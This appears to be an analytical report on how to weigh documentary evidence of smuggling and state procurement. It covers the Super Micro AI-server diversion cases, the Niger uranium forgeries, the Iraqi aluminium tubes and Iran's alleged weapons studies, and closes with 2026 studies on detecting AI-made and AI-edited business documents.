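The $2.5 billion figure covers everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors give a total for servers that went to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled machines were diverted. Citing the larger sum as the proven value of servers in China would be wrong.

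#### The count of 2,107 servers

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Nonpro Archive adds that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

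In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented, and that the real servers had already gone to China. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes prosecutors as saying one auditor was "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense".

Even if all 2,107 machines had been real, they would probably have accounted for much less than $2.5 billion. At about $281,000 per server, the price Lui allegedly paid in early 2024, that sum would buy about 8,900 servers. Newer models cost more, but 2,107 servers would have to average nearly $1.2 million each to account for all the money. The audit may have covered only some of the orders or one of several sites, in which case its result would not apply to the rest.

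It was also odd that the servers were in a warehouse. Servers of this kind lose value quickly and earn nothing in a box, so a buyer storing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth needs a good explanation. There could be an honest one, such as a delay in connecting a data centre to power. An auditor could have checked this by asking the data centre's owner, rather than Company-1, how much space and electricity Company-1 had rented.

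#### The hair dryer

The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection of Company-1's servers for December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it. The Justice Department says they unboxed dummies, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the visit.

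During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer. The Justice Department describes all this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived.

The stickers make this episode useful for checking other trails. A serial number links a particular machine to the manufacturer's record of its sale, but an inspector who matches the number on a sticker to the invoice has checked only the sticker. Even an authentic photograph of a sticker with a genuine number does not identify the machine it is attached to. To confirm that the machine is the one on the invoice, the inspector would have to switch it on and read the number stored in its electronics, which a non-working replica cannot supply.

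A checker who telephoned Super Micro might also have been misled. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes Liaw as head of business development and Chang as a sales manager. Both would have been natural people to ask about Company-1, and prosecutors allege that both were part of the scheme. Compliance staff who did not depend on the sale would have been a more reliable source, although they too were allegedly deceived in August.

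The company says it is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the men had deceived it. In August 2026, after an internal investigation, the company announced dismissals among its sales, technical support and business development staff (Fortune, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission has subpoenaed it for documents about its customers, including Company-1.

#### What the guilty plea settles

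Sun first pleaded not guilty. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story based on a court filing, says he changed his plea on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three.

EconoTimes instead refers to a plea agreement of 12 November. That may be the date of a later document, but Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, had already reported on 10 October that Sun had pleaded guilty as part of a deal, so the October date is the better one for the plea. Both sources put his sentencing in September 2027.

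Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia* gave 2 November 2026 as the date of Liaw's trial. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that on 10 June the court delayed the trial to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. EconoTimes wrote in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027 but did not call this the trial. It could be a new trial date or a separate hearing, so March 2027 is the last date that a report clearly ties to the trial.

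Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy to send servers to China. It doesn't prove every figure in the indictment, and it doesn't bind Liaw, whose lawyers can point out that Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask and has yet to be sentenced. The obstruction count fits the staged inspection, but neither AsiaOne nor Constantin lists the acts Sun admitted in court.

Two genuine official releases in this case also quote the same statement differently. In the Justice Department's release, James Barnacle of the FBI says the defendants diverted "hundreds of servers". In the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he says they conspired to divert "significant quantities". The second wording is more consistent with the sum involved, since $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers at Lui's price. An analyst who found two such versions of a leaked invoice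 would probably suspect somebody had altered one of them.

### An audit before the sale in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* that the nine included two Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, whom prosecutors called the "core figure". This Chang is not the Steven Chang in the New York case.

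Both companies required an in-person visit before approving an order of more than eight servers, to confirm that the buyer had somewhere to put them. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee took unsuspecting colleagues to a real data centre and hid that the supposed user, a company called Flying Tiger, had leased far too little space there. The manager then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale of 130 servers in three phases.

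According to the indictment, 74 of the servers went to China, at least some of them through Indonesia and Japan. Officials stopped the other 56 at Taiwan's border. Mills values those 56 at over $15 million, or about $268,000 each, but also reports a US price of roughly $500,000 for a B300 server. The two figures may measure different things, such as a declared value and a market price, and anyone checking an invoice against them would need to know what each one measures.

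This inspection took place before the sale, when there were no servers to count, so nobody needed dummy machines. The visitors could have reported truthfully that the data centre existed, had power and was in use. They needed to see Flying Tiger's lease and confirm it with the data centre's operator. A second visit after delivery could have caught the diversion, though the first phase might already have left by then.

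Breaking US export controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged eight of the nine with breach of trust and document forgery. A forgery conviction would show that a document was false, but proving that the servers reached China would still require shipping evidence.

### The fraud charges in Singapore

Singaporean prosecutors took a similar approach in February 2025, when they charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. One charge concerns a claim that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

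K. Shanmugam, then the minister for home affairs and law, said Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. He said the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. The prosecution can go ahead without establishing the final destination, because the offence under Singapore's law is deceiving the supplier. A guilty verdict would therefore establish that the declared end user was false, but might not identify the real one.

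In August 2025 the court adjourned the case again, until 28 November, and no trial had yet taken place. Accusers who cite it as a proven case of smuggling to China would be wrong, because there had been no verdict and the charge was for a different offence.

### When the papers wrongly clear a buyer

A file on Company-1 in September 2025 could have held a signed end-use statement, a lease and an audit report with a count of 2,107 machines. To an outsider, these would have looked like separate confirmations. If the indictment is right, the same small group arranged all three, so they were closer to a single source than to three independent ones.

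| Evidence that seems to clear the buyer | How it can mislead | A check that could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate from a real company | The signer never meant to keep the promise | A visit after delivery, and evidence that the machines are doing work |
| Delivery verification | The goods arrived and then left | The importing country's later export records |
| Data-centre lease | The lease is false, or covers too little space | The landlord's own figures for space and power |
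| Count of machines | Some or all are replicas | Machines that the inspector chooses at random and switches on |
| Matching serial-number stickers | Someone moved the stickers | A number read from the running machine |

The inspector's independence matters as much as the method. In the New York and Taiwan cases, people accused of taking part in the scheme helped arrange the audits. Someone with no stake in the sale should choose the inspectors, pay for their travel and decide which machines they test. Short notice would also help, because it takes time to set out thousands of replicas.

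None of these checks can guarantee that a server will stay where it was inspected. A buyer could show an inspector real, working servers on Monday and ship them elsewhere on Friday, so a clean inspection clears the buyer only up to that date.

### When the papers wrongly implicate a state

Suppose a newspaper receives a certificate in which a Chinese military institute declares itself the end user of 400 Nvidia servers and promises not to resell them. The letterhead is right, and the official who apparently signed it exists.

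The first problem with this document is that it names a Chinese military institute as the end user. Buyers produce end-user certificates to get sales approved, and naming such an institute would normally get the sale refused. The false papers in the American cases named users outside China, as in the failed Thai orders. A certificate that openly names a forbidden user is much more useful to an accuser than to a smuggler.

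This is a reason for suspicion rather than proof of forgery. A smuggler might keep an honest contract with the real customer alongside the false papers for the manufacturer, and a dealer outside the United States might ask for a true certificate to protect itself. The newspaper should therefore ask who received the certificate and why they needed it. If a seller or licensing office has a copy it received before the alleged shipment, the document at least played a part in a real transaction. If the only copy came from the newspaper's source, nothing connects it to a sale.

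The newspaper should also ask the institute, but a denial alone would be weak evidence, because the institute would probably issue one whether it was guilty or innocent. Details that outsiders can check would be more useful, such as proof that the official had left before the signature date or that the certificate number belongs to a different purchase. An admission would be strong evidence, since the institute would have little reason to make a false one.

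A certificate that names a ministry in a third country, such as Malaysia, is more dangerous to misread. Smugglers have good reason to forge one, as the Nigerian case shows, so even if the certificate is fake, the chips may well be real and on their way to somebody else. The ministry can confirm whether it issued the certificate, and the country's customs service can confirm whether the servers arrived. If the ministry denies issuing it and the servers never arrived, the certificate is evidence against whoever submitted it. If the ministry denies issuing it but the servers did arrive, another buyer in Malaysia may have used the ministry's name.

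An inspection can also wrongly implicate a buyer. Missing servers may be at a repair shop or in another data centre, or the buyer may have sold them lawfully. Even a room full of replicas shows only that somebody wanted to hide that the real machines were gone. In the New York case, prosecutors tie the servers to China through encrypted messages about delivery locations there. Inspectors who found the replicas but had no such messages would have strong grounds to accuse Company-1, but they could not yet say which country received its servers.

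## Forged and misread procurement evidence in past accusations against states

The false papers in the American chip cases mostly hid a buyer in China. The best-known papers that instead showed a state making a purchase it had not made were letters describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites for the United Nations, found that the letters were forged. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

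In the same period, US intelligence agencies misread a real attempt by Iraq to buy aluminium tubes. Governments have also argued for two decades over papers about nuclear weapons research in Iran. Iran calls the papers forgeries.

### A contract without its letterhead

On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to send several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 the same service supplied what it called the verbatim text of an agreement. According to that text, the two governments had signed a deal for 500 tons a year at meetings on 5 and 6 July 2000. The uranium was probably yellowcake, an ore concentrate that needs much more processing before it can be used in a reactor or a bomb. The CIA issued a third report in March.

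American analysts therefore had the words of the agreement but no signature or stamp to compare with a genuine one. They did not know how the foreign service had obtained the text, though a CIA analyst who asked was told the source was "very credible". Most of the details they could check looked right. The reports gave the names and posts of seven officials, and the details for the two senior officials were correct. Those for two of the junior officials were wrong, but few people in Washington would have noticed. One report mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A real clerk could have made the same mistake, so it justified little more than a closer look.

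The story also matched a real trip. Wissam Zahawie, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, visited Niger in February 1999, and American intelligence learned of the plans at the time. Some analysts thought this supported the new reports. But a forger who had heard about the trip could have built the story around it, and The New Yorker's *Who Lied to Whom?* (2003) reported that some IAEA investigators suspected this had happened.

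### Where 500 tons would have come from

The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, doubted the sale from the start, mainly because a French-led consortium ran both of Niger's uranium mines, not because of the paperwork. In November 2001 the consortium's director told the US embassy there was "no possibility" that Niger's government had diverted any of the 3,000 tons of yellowcake the mines produced. The alleged deal would have taken 500 tons, a sixth of that, every year. A former mining minister later said that the French kept tight control of the uranium from the mine until it was aboard ship in Benin. To deliver the uranium to Iraq, Niger would have needed the consortium's help or a way to hide the loss from it.

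The reports also put Niger's annual production at 4,000 tons, a thousand more than the mining companies said they had produced in 2001. The CIA later pointed out that one of the two mines in the story was flooded and that Iraq already had about 550 tons of uranium in storage. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the IAEA inspected the existing stock, and a government with a secret weapons programme might have wanted uranium that was not under inspection.

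None of this ruled out an attempt to buy uranium. INR itself allowed that a few officials might have conspired to arrange a sale for their own gain. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask his contacts in Niger. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 presidential inquiry into US intelligence on Iraq, Wilson reported that a former prime minister knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. But the former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 about "expanding commercial relations" and had taken this to mean uranium. He let the subject drop because of UN sanctions.

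INR thought Wilson's findings supported its doubts. Most analysts, however, thought they made the original reports more credible, according to an official US report quoted by The Washington Times (2004). These analysts had expected Niger to deny a sale whether or not one had occurred, so they gave the denials little weight. The only new fact they saw in the findings was the Iraqi delegation.

### Nearly four months in American hands

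The papers surfaced on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist took copies to the US embassy in Rome and asked for help authenticating them. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. IRmep, a research group in Washington, says the man asking for the money was Rocco Martino and the dossier was 17 pages long.

An INR analyst was suspicious almost immediately and joked in an email about the "funky" stamp of Niger's embassy. Another paper in the package described a military campaign against the world's major powers, run through that embassy, with both Iraq and Iran taking part. The two countries had fought each other for eight years in the 1980s, and the analyst found the idea completely implausible. The uranium papers bore the same stamp, so the analyst doubted them too.

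INR handed out copies at a meeting of several agencies on 16 October. The CIA's representatives did not remember taking one, but investigators later found copies in a CIA vault. The agency's Iraq analysts had not asked for the papers, because they thought they already had the full text. They asked for copies in January 2003, after the INR analyst wrote that the agreement was probably a hoax, and received them on 16 January. The State Department finished translating them on 7 February, and the translation lost some of the signs of forgery.

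By then President George W. Bush had used the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January, telling Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The WMD Commission found that nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the line. Yet the previous October, the CIA had persuaded the White House to cut a similar line from another speech, arguing that the evidence was weak.

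### A few hours at the IAEA

The IAEA had asked for the papers in September 2002, soon after Britain published its own dossier on Iraq, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. The United States handed them over on 4 February 2003. It warned that it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims, but added that the reports might show Iraq was looking for an undeclared source of yellowcake.

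The IAEA's nuclear inspectors for Iraq, led by Jacques Baute, recognized within a few hours that the papers were fake. The agency informed the US mission in Vienna on 3 March, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March. The table combines errors listed by the WMD Commission with others reported by Prospect and CNN (2003).

| Error | What a checker needed | Would a typed copy show it? |
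|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2000 described as a Wednesday | A calendar | Yes |
| A letter of October 2000 in the name of Allele Habibou, foreign minister until 1989 | A list of Niger's ministers | Yes, if it included the name and date |
| An out-of-date law cited as authority for the sale | Niger's current laws | Yes |
| Paper from a military government of the 1980s | A genuine letter from 2000 | No |
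| A "childlike" version of the president's signature | A genuine signature | No |
| Irregular stamps | Genuine stamps | No |

The Independent reported that the minister had resigned 11 years before the date on his letter, while CNN reported that he had been out of office for 14 years. CNN may have counted to 2003, when it ran the story, instead of to 2000, the year on the letter. Accounts of the package's size also range from half a dozen letters to 17 pages, perhaps because some people counted letters and others counted pages.

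ElBaradei explained in his statement to the Council, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that inspectors had obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government and compared their form, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed with the result. The comparison was much better evidence than the denials from Iraq and Niger.

Zahawie's interview with the inspectors shows that a denial may not dispel suspicion. According to an Independent on Sunday account relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), they asked him whether he had signed a letter to Niger on 6 July 2000. He replied that any such letter must be a forgery. The inspectors did not show him the letter, and the next day he learned that ElBaradei was dissatisfied and felt Zahawie knew more than he would say.

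Nobody has firmly established who made the letters. A source close to the UN investigation suspected someone at Niger's embassy in Rome who wanted quick money, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy*. An IAEA official told The New Yorker only that somebody had cut and pasted old letterheads and signatures. A money motive would explain the poor workmanship, since the forger had to convince a buyer rather than a laboratory, but so could a political aim and little time.

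As the documents moved through Washington, their origin was misreported in a way that made them seem more credible. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, written on 11 March 2003, accepted the IAEA's finding but said that a foreign government had provided the documents. A foreign government had provided the earlier reports, but the documents that reached the Rome embassy came from a journalist whose source was asking for money, which should have made any reader more cautious.

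### Confirmations that confirmed nothing

In November 2002 a French official told American diplomats that France had its own information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. This must have looked like strong support, because France had been sceptical about much of the case against Iraq and French companies ran Niger's uranium mines. On 4 March 2003 the Americans learned that the French assessment was based on the same forged documents they already had.

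Also in November, the US Navy reported that a large quantity of Niger's uranium, supposedly sold to Iraq, was in a warehouse in Benin. The report included the telephone number of a businessman who was willing to talk about the deal, but no one called him. An American officer visited the warehouse on 17 December and saw what looked like bales of cotton, but he had no radiation detector and could not tell what was behind them. In January another foreign service reported that the uranium stored there was on its way to France, which would have been normal, since Niger's uranium ordinarily left through Benin.

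The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still cited the warehouse report in June 2003, three months after the Niger forgery became public. The report had originally seemed believable partly because of the forged Niger papers, but it kept circulating as if it were separate evidence.

### What the forgery left open

ElBaradei wrote in the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that the specific allegations were unfounded, but that exposing the letters did not show Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

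Britain maintained that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. PBS (2004) reported that a 2004 review led by Lord Butler backed the claim and found that it had not rested on the forged papers, because Britain did not have them when it made its assessment. An official British account reproduced by Scoop describes two sources of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who reported that Iraq had expressed interest in buying uranium but were unsure whether anyone had signed a contract or shipped any.

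Butler's argument answers the charge that Britain relied on forged documents, but it does not show that the two sources were right. Most of the evidence found after the invasion suggests they were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme described only two contacts with Niger after 1998: Zahawie's visit to invite Niger's president to Baghdad, and a visit by a minister from Niger who wanted to buy oil.

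He had reasons to deny a uranium deal, but the team also recovered an oil contract dated 26 June 2001. It also found, in Iraqi intelligence files, a May 2001 report from the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi about a Ugandan businessman who had offered to sell uranium. The embassy had turned him down because of sanctions. These records make it unlikely that Iraq was seriously seeking uranium around that time, though they cannot rule out that an Iraqi official raised the subject in Niger in 1999.

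### The tubes that were for rockets

Iraq's order for aluminium tubes and the paperwork for it were genuine. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, 7075-T6, each 90 centimetres long and 81 millimetres across. A shipment seized abroad gave them samples to test.

The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for bombs. The US Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear laboratories, thought they were bodies for small artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, and Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 that the rocket used the same alloy.

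The CIA was more confident because the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, the specialists' two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002, considering the information unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

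Analysts also misread the price. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment, treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as high enough to show that the purchase was a priority for Iraq. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for looser specifications. The department also noticed that Iraq was using several agents, collecting quotes in different countries and haggling, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret one.

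The CIA's view had some basis. Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and before 1991 Iraq had hidden a much larger nuclear programme than anyone suspected. The specifications were also oddly strict for a rocket. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had been making the same rockets with less precise tubes. It attributed the strict specifications largely to engineers who feared a demanding boss and hoped that tighter requirements would improve accuracy.

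The worst mistake was how analysts treated Iraq's own explanation. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's specialists called this a cover story. Evidence for rockets could then count as evidence of deception, so almost nothing could have changed their minds. Their suspicion would have been more useful if they had first decided what they would expect to find in a real rocket programme.

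Iraq gave IAEA inspectors design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, which showed why the specifications for the tubes kept changing. Engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and later committees altered them each time the project ran into trouble. Iraq could have faked a few such papers to support a cover story, but faking records of years of disagreement over rocket parts would have taken a remarkable effort. On the same day as the Niger finding, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

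UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing the aluminium tubes for any purpose, so the accusers had identified a real violation even though they were wrong about the nuclear programme. Someone with a genuine invoice for Nvidia servers could make a similar mistake, because the purchase may break export rules without showing that the buyer is building weapons.

The tubes did far more damage than the Niger letters. They were the main basis for the estimate's judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, whereas the uranium claim was not among its key judgements. Only the Energy Department gave significant weight to the reports of uranium purchases in Africa. It was right about the tubes but still agreed that the programme had restarted, partly because of those reports. The forgery may therefore have helped to keep the department on the majority's side, though it may have made no difference,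 since the department's own analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to contradict the majority just before a war.

### Iran's alleged weapons studies

In 2005 the United States began sharing with the IAEA a collection of documents that the agency later called the "alleged studies". The collection contains more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, drawings and presentations. They describe work on converting uranium into a compound called green salt, on high explosives, and on fitting a new payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Iran said the documents were forgeries.

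By 2008 the IAEA thought the documents about Iran came from several sources and different periods, and that they were detailed and generally consistent. But it had received much of the material only as electronic files, which can't be used to test the age of ink or paper. It also did not have permission to give Iran copies of everything, which made it harder for Iran to find the kind of specific error that had exposed the Niger letters.

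Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) sets out much of the case for forgery. The IAEA's reports did not mention any forensic tests of the documents, or any request for test results from the governments that held them. Iranian officials pointed to technical mistakes and to named people who, they said, did not exist. A senior IAEA official remembered reading in The Washington Post that three laboratories had examined the papers and one had doubted them, but the article had reported only computer simulations of the missile studies at Sandia National Laboratories. Simulations can test whether a design would work, but they provide very little evidence of who drew it.

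The best argument for the documents is that other evidence supported them. In its November 2011 report, the IAEA said more than ten countries had given it information, including records of purchases, travel and payments. It had also interviewed people connected with the secret network that supplied Iran with nuclear technology. Iran accepted that some of the names, organisations and events in the documents were real, but said the work had civilian or ordinary military purposes. The agency judged the information credible overall.

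A foreign supplier's files can provide an independent record. If a report describes an experiment that needs an unusual switch, and the supplier has a genuine request for that switch from an Iranian buyer, the two records support each other. But a forger with access to intelligence about Iran's purchases could have written the report to match them. Information from ten governments may also come from fewer than ten sources, as France's information about Niger had shown. Many of the items also had other uses, so a real order for them could be misread, as Iraq's orders for tubes were.

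The 2011 report concluded that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive in a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of it might have continued. In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA still found a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activity afterwards, but said the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

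In its 2015 assessment, the IAEA also judged the green-salt design to be technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared nuclear programme. This gave the sceptics some support, because a forger who knew little about that programme might have produced such a design. But a small Iranian team working in secret, without help from the country's best chemists, might also have produced it.

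Later evidence has strengthened the case that Iran did secret nuclear work. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken the weapons programme's archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Iran called that material fake as well. IAEA inspectors then found uranium particles at places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. The particles are physical evidence of undeclared material, whether or not the documents are authentic. They do not authenticate any particular page that the IAEA received in 2005, so there could still be a forged page among genuine ones.

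### How quickly the truth came out

| | Niger letters | Aluminium tubes | Iranian documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the accusation | A foreign intelligence service, then papers from a seller in Rome | A real order and a seized shipment | Files from the United States, with later information from other countries |
| Time to a correct answer | Nearly 17 months after the first CIA report, but a few hours once the inspectors had the papers | About two months for the Energy Department, and two years for the IAEA's report of March 2003 | No agreed answer on whether every document is genuine |
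| Most useful check | Comparison with genuine letters from Niger | Comparison with the rocket that Iraq had declared | Comparison with purchase records, interviews and, later, physical samples |
| Effect on policy | A line in a presidential speech and a small part in the October 2002 estimate | The main basis for the estimate's judgement on nuclear weapons | Support for sanctions after 2011; the 2015 assessment let the IAEA's board close the inquiry |

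In both Iraqi cases, some US officials had good reasons for doubt long before the war. INR doubted the uranium sale from the first report, and the Energy Department had identified the matching rocket by May 2001. The people with the answer could not persuade the agencies writing the main assessments, so better forensic technology would not have helped much. INR's objection to the uranium claim appeared in the estimate's pages about aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the claim itself.

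Intelligence agencies were also slow to correct their errors. The CIA did not recall its three Niger reports until April 2003, after the invasion. The WMD Commission also found that the October 2002 estimate included information from a person already known to be a fabricator, because the DIA had failed to make sure that other agencies stopped using it. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the agency had still not published a new assessment.

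The Niger letters were also unusually bad forgeries. A senior IAEA official told Prospect that he could not imagine a serious intelligence agency producing them. A forger with one genuine letter from 2000 and a list of ministers could have avoided most of the errors in the table. The inspectors would then have had to check the letters against the mining companies' production and shipping records, which a forger in Rome could not have altered.

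We cannot tell from these cases how often forged accusations succeed. We know the Niger letters were forged because the IAEA examined them, and we know much about Iraq's purchases because inspectors made 237 visits in under four months and an occupying army later opened the government's files. Few accused states receive that much attention. Forgeries submitted to the International Court of Justice were also discovered because the opposing state had a strong reason to look for mistakes.

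Nobody can calculate the success rate of forgeries, because a forgery that worked would still be on file as a true report, and one that an embassy clerk threw away in the first week would probably not be on file at all. The Niger letters were clumsy, but that doesn't show that most forgeries are, since clumsy ones are the easiest to catch.

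## Tests of AI-made business documents and of the tools that detect them

The IAEA exposed the Niger letters within hours because their forger had made crude mistakes. AI tools can now produce much more convincing documents, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often people and software detect them. Most tests used receipts, bank statements and forms rather than export declarations or air waybills, so their error rates are only a rough guide for shipping documents.

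### Whole documents made by AI

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) mixed 300 genuine receipts with 935 made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five AI models judged whether each receipt was AI-made. Thirty people rated how realistic the receipts looked out of five, and the researchers counted a score of three or less as a verdict of "fake".

| Judge | AI-made receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
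|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Grok 4 caught all but one of the fakes because it labeled almost everything fake. A detector's catch rate therefore means little unless its false-alarm rate is also reported.

The main weakness of the fakes was arithmetic. The image generator drew plausible numbers without adding them up, and Claude reported a wrong total on 97.2% of the fakes. The human raters looked only at appearance and spent a median of 14 seconds on each image, so they had little chance of noticing. A forger could correct the sums. The researchers estimated that the best model would still do nearly as well by relying on other flaws, such as implausible addresses, but they did not test this on corrected receipts. They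 also stored the fakes as PNG files and the genuine receipts as JPEGs, so some models may have picked up on compression marks rather than signs of forgery.

Images from newer generators are harder to detect. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including receipts, and made 1,200 imitations with six generators. The 136 members of the public who took part were right 64.8% of the time, but they did no better than guessing on images from the two strongest generators. They also mistook genuine receipts and lists for fakes 51.3% of the time, though the collection had only 20 of these.

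The four AI models in the same study made the opposite mistake. They never flagged a genuine image, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini 3 Pro Image. Because they passed nearly all of these good fakes, a pass from one of them is very weak evidence that a document is genuine.

### Genuine documents with a few details changed

Someone who wants to exaggerate a chip order may only need to change the quantity on a genuine invoice. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to change one field, usually a number, in each of 4,061 genuine receipts and forms. The edits covered a median of 0.9% of the image, and each took less than a second and cost about one US cent. The researchers discarded garbled results, as a forger presumably would.

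They then tested three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and the 812 originals. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine document. Guessing scores 0.5. TruFor, a general detector of image forgery, scored 0.751. DocTamper, a detector trained specifically on documents, scored 0.563, and GPT-4o scored 0.509. DocTamper had scored 0.98 on the older kind of edit it was trained on, so an expert who quotes a detector's accuracy should also say which forgeries it was measured on.

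*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose documents most resemble a leaked dossier. AI agents edited 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar records to replace the owner's identity with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 PDFs. Three people with experience of checking loan documents each reviewed one applicant's package without knowing it had been altered. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) mentioned anything that the editing had changed.

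The reviewers caught 14 files, all because account or taxpayer numbers did not match. They caught 9 of the 23 files in which the numbers disagreed within the file, but only 5 of the 78 in which the mismatch was visible only by comparison with another file. They caught none of the 31 files without a mismatch. Some reviewers thought that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same features.

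Three reviewers are too few to establish a general rate, and they were paid only $25 or $30 each. The packages contained no unaltered files, so the study can't measure the false-alarm rate. Ren also works for Scam.ai, which develops document-fraud detection, and is an author of the GPT-4o receipt study and *AIForge-Doc*. The three results therefore come from overlapping teams with a commercial interest in the problem, although they rest on different documents and tests.

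An analyst would probably examine a leaked chip dossier more closely than a loan processor examines documents on a first pass. But comparing numbers was the only method that worked in this experiment, and the reviewers rarely compared them across files.

### Unfamiliar generators and poor copies

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, so it may miss forgeries made with a different one. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, made nearly 794,000 fake images containing text and trained a detector to classify images as genuine, wholly AI-made or partly edited, a task where guessing would be right about a third of the time. It was right 93.2% of the time on familiar generators, 80.8% on unfamiliar ones, and 61.7% on fakes that people made by hand with four commercial apps.

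The detector was much worse at locating text altered by the commercial apps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alterations found with the share of findings that are correct, fell from 83.6 out of 100 on familiar generators to 12.3 on the apps. An expert using it might correctly conclude that somebody had edited an invoice but be unable to show which line.

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on 27,000 AI-made document images mixed with genuine ones. The best averaged 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors did worst on files that had been electronic from the start, as most modern invoices are. On one set of these, SICA, a detector designed to cover document forgery, was right only 8.3% of the time. Half the files were genuine, so it must have misclassified at least 83% of the genuine files and at least 83% of the fakes.

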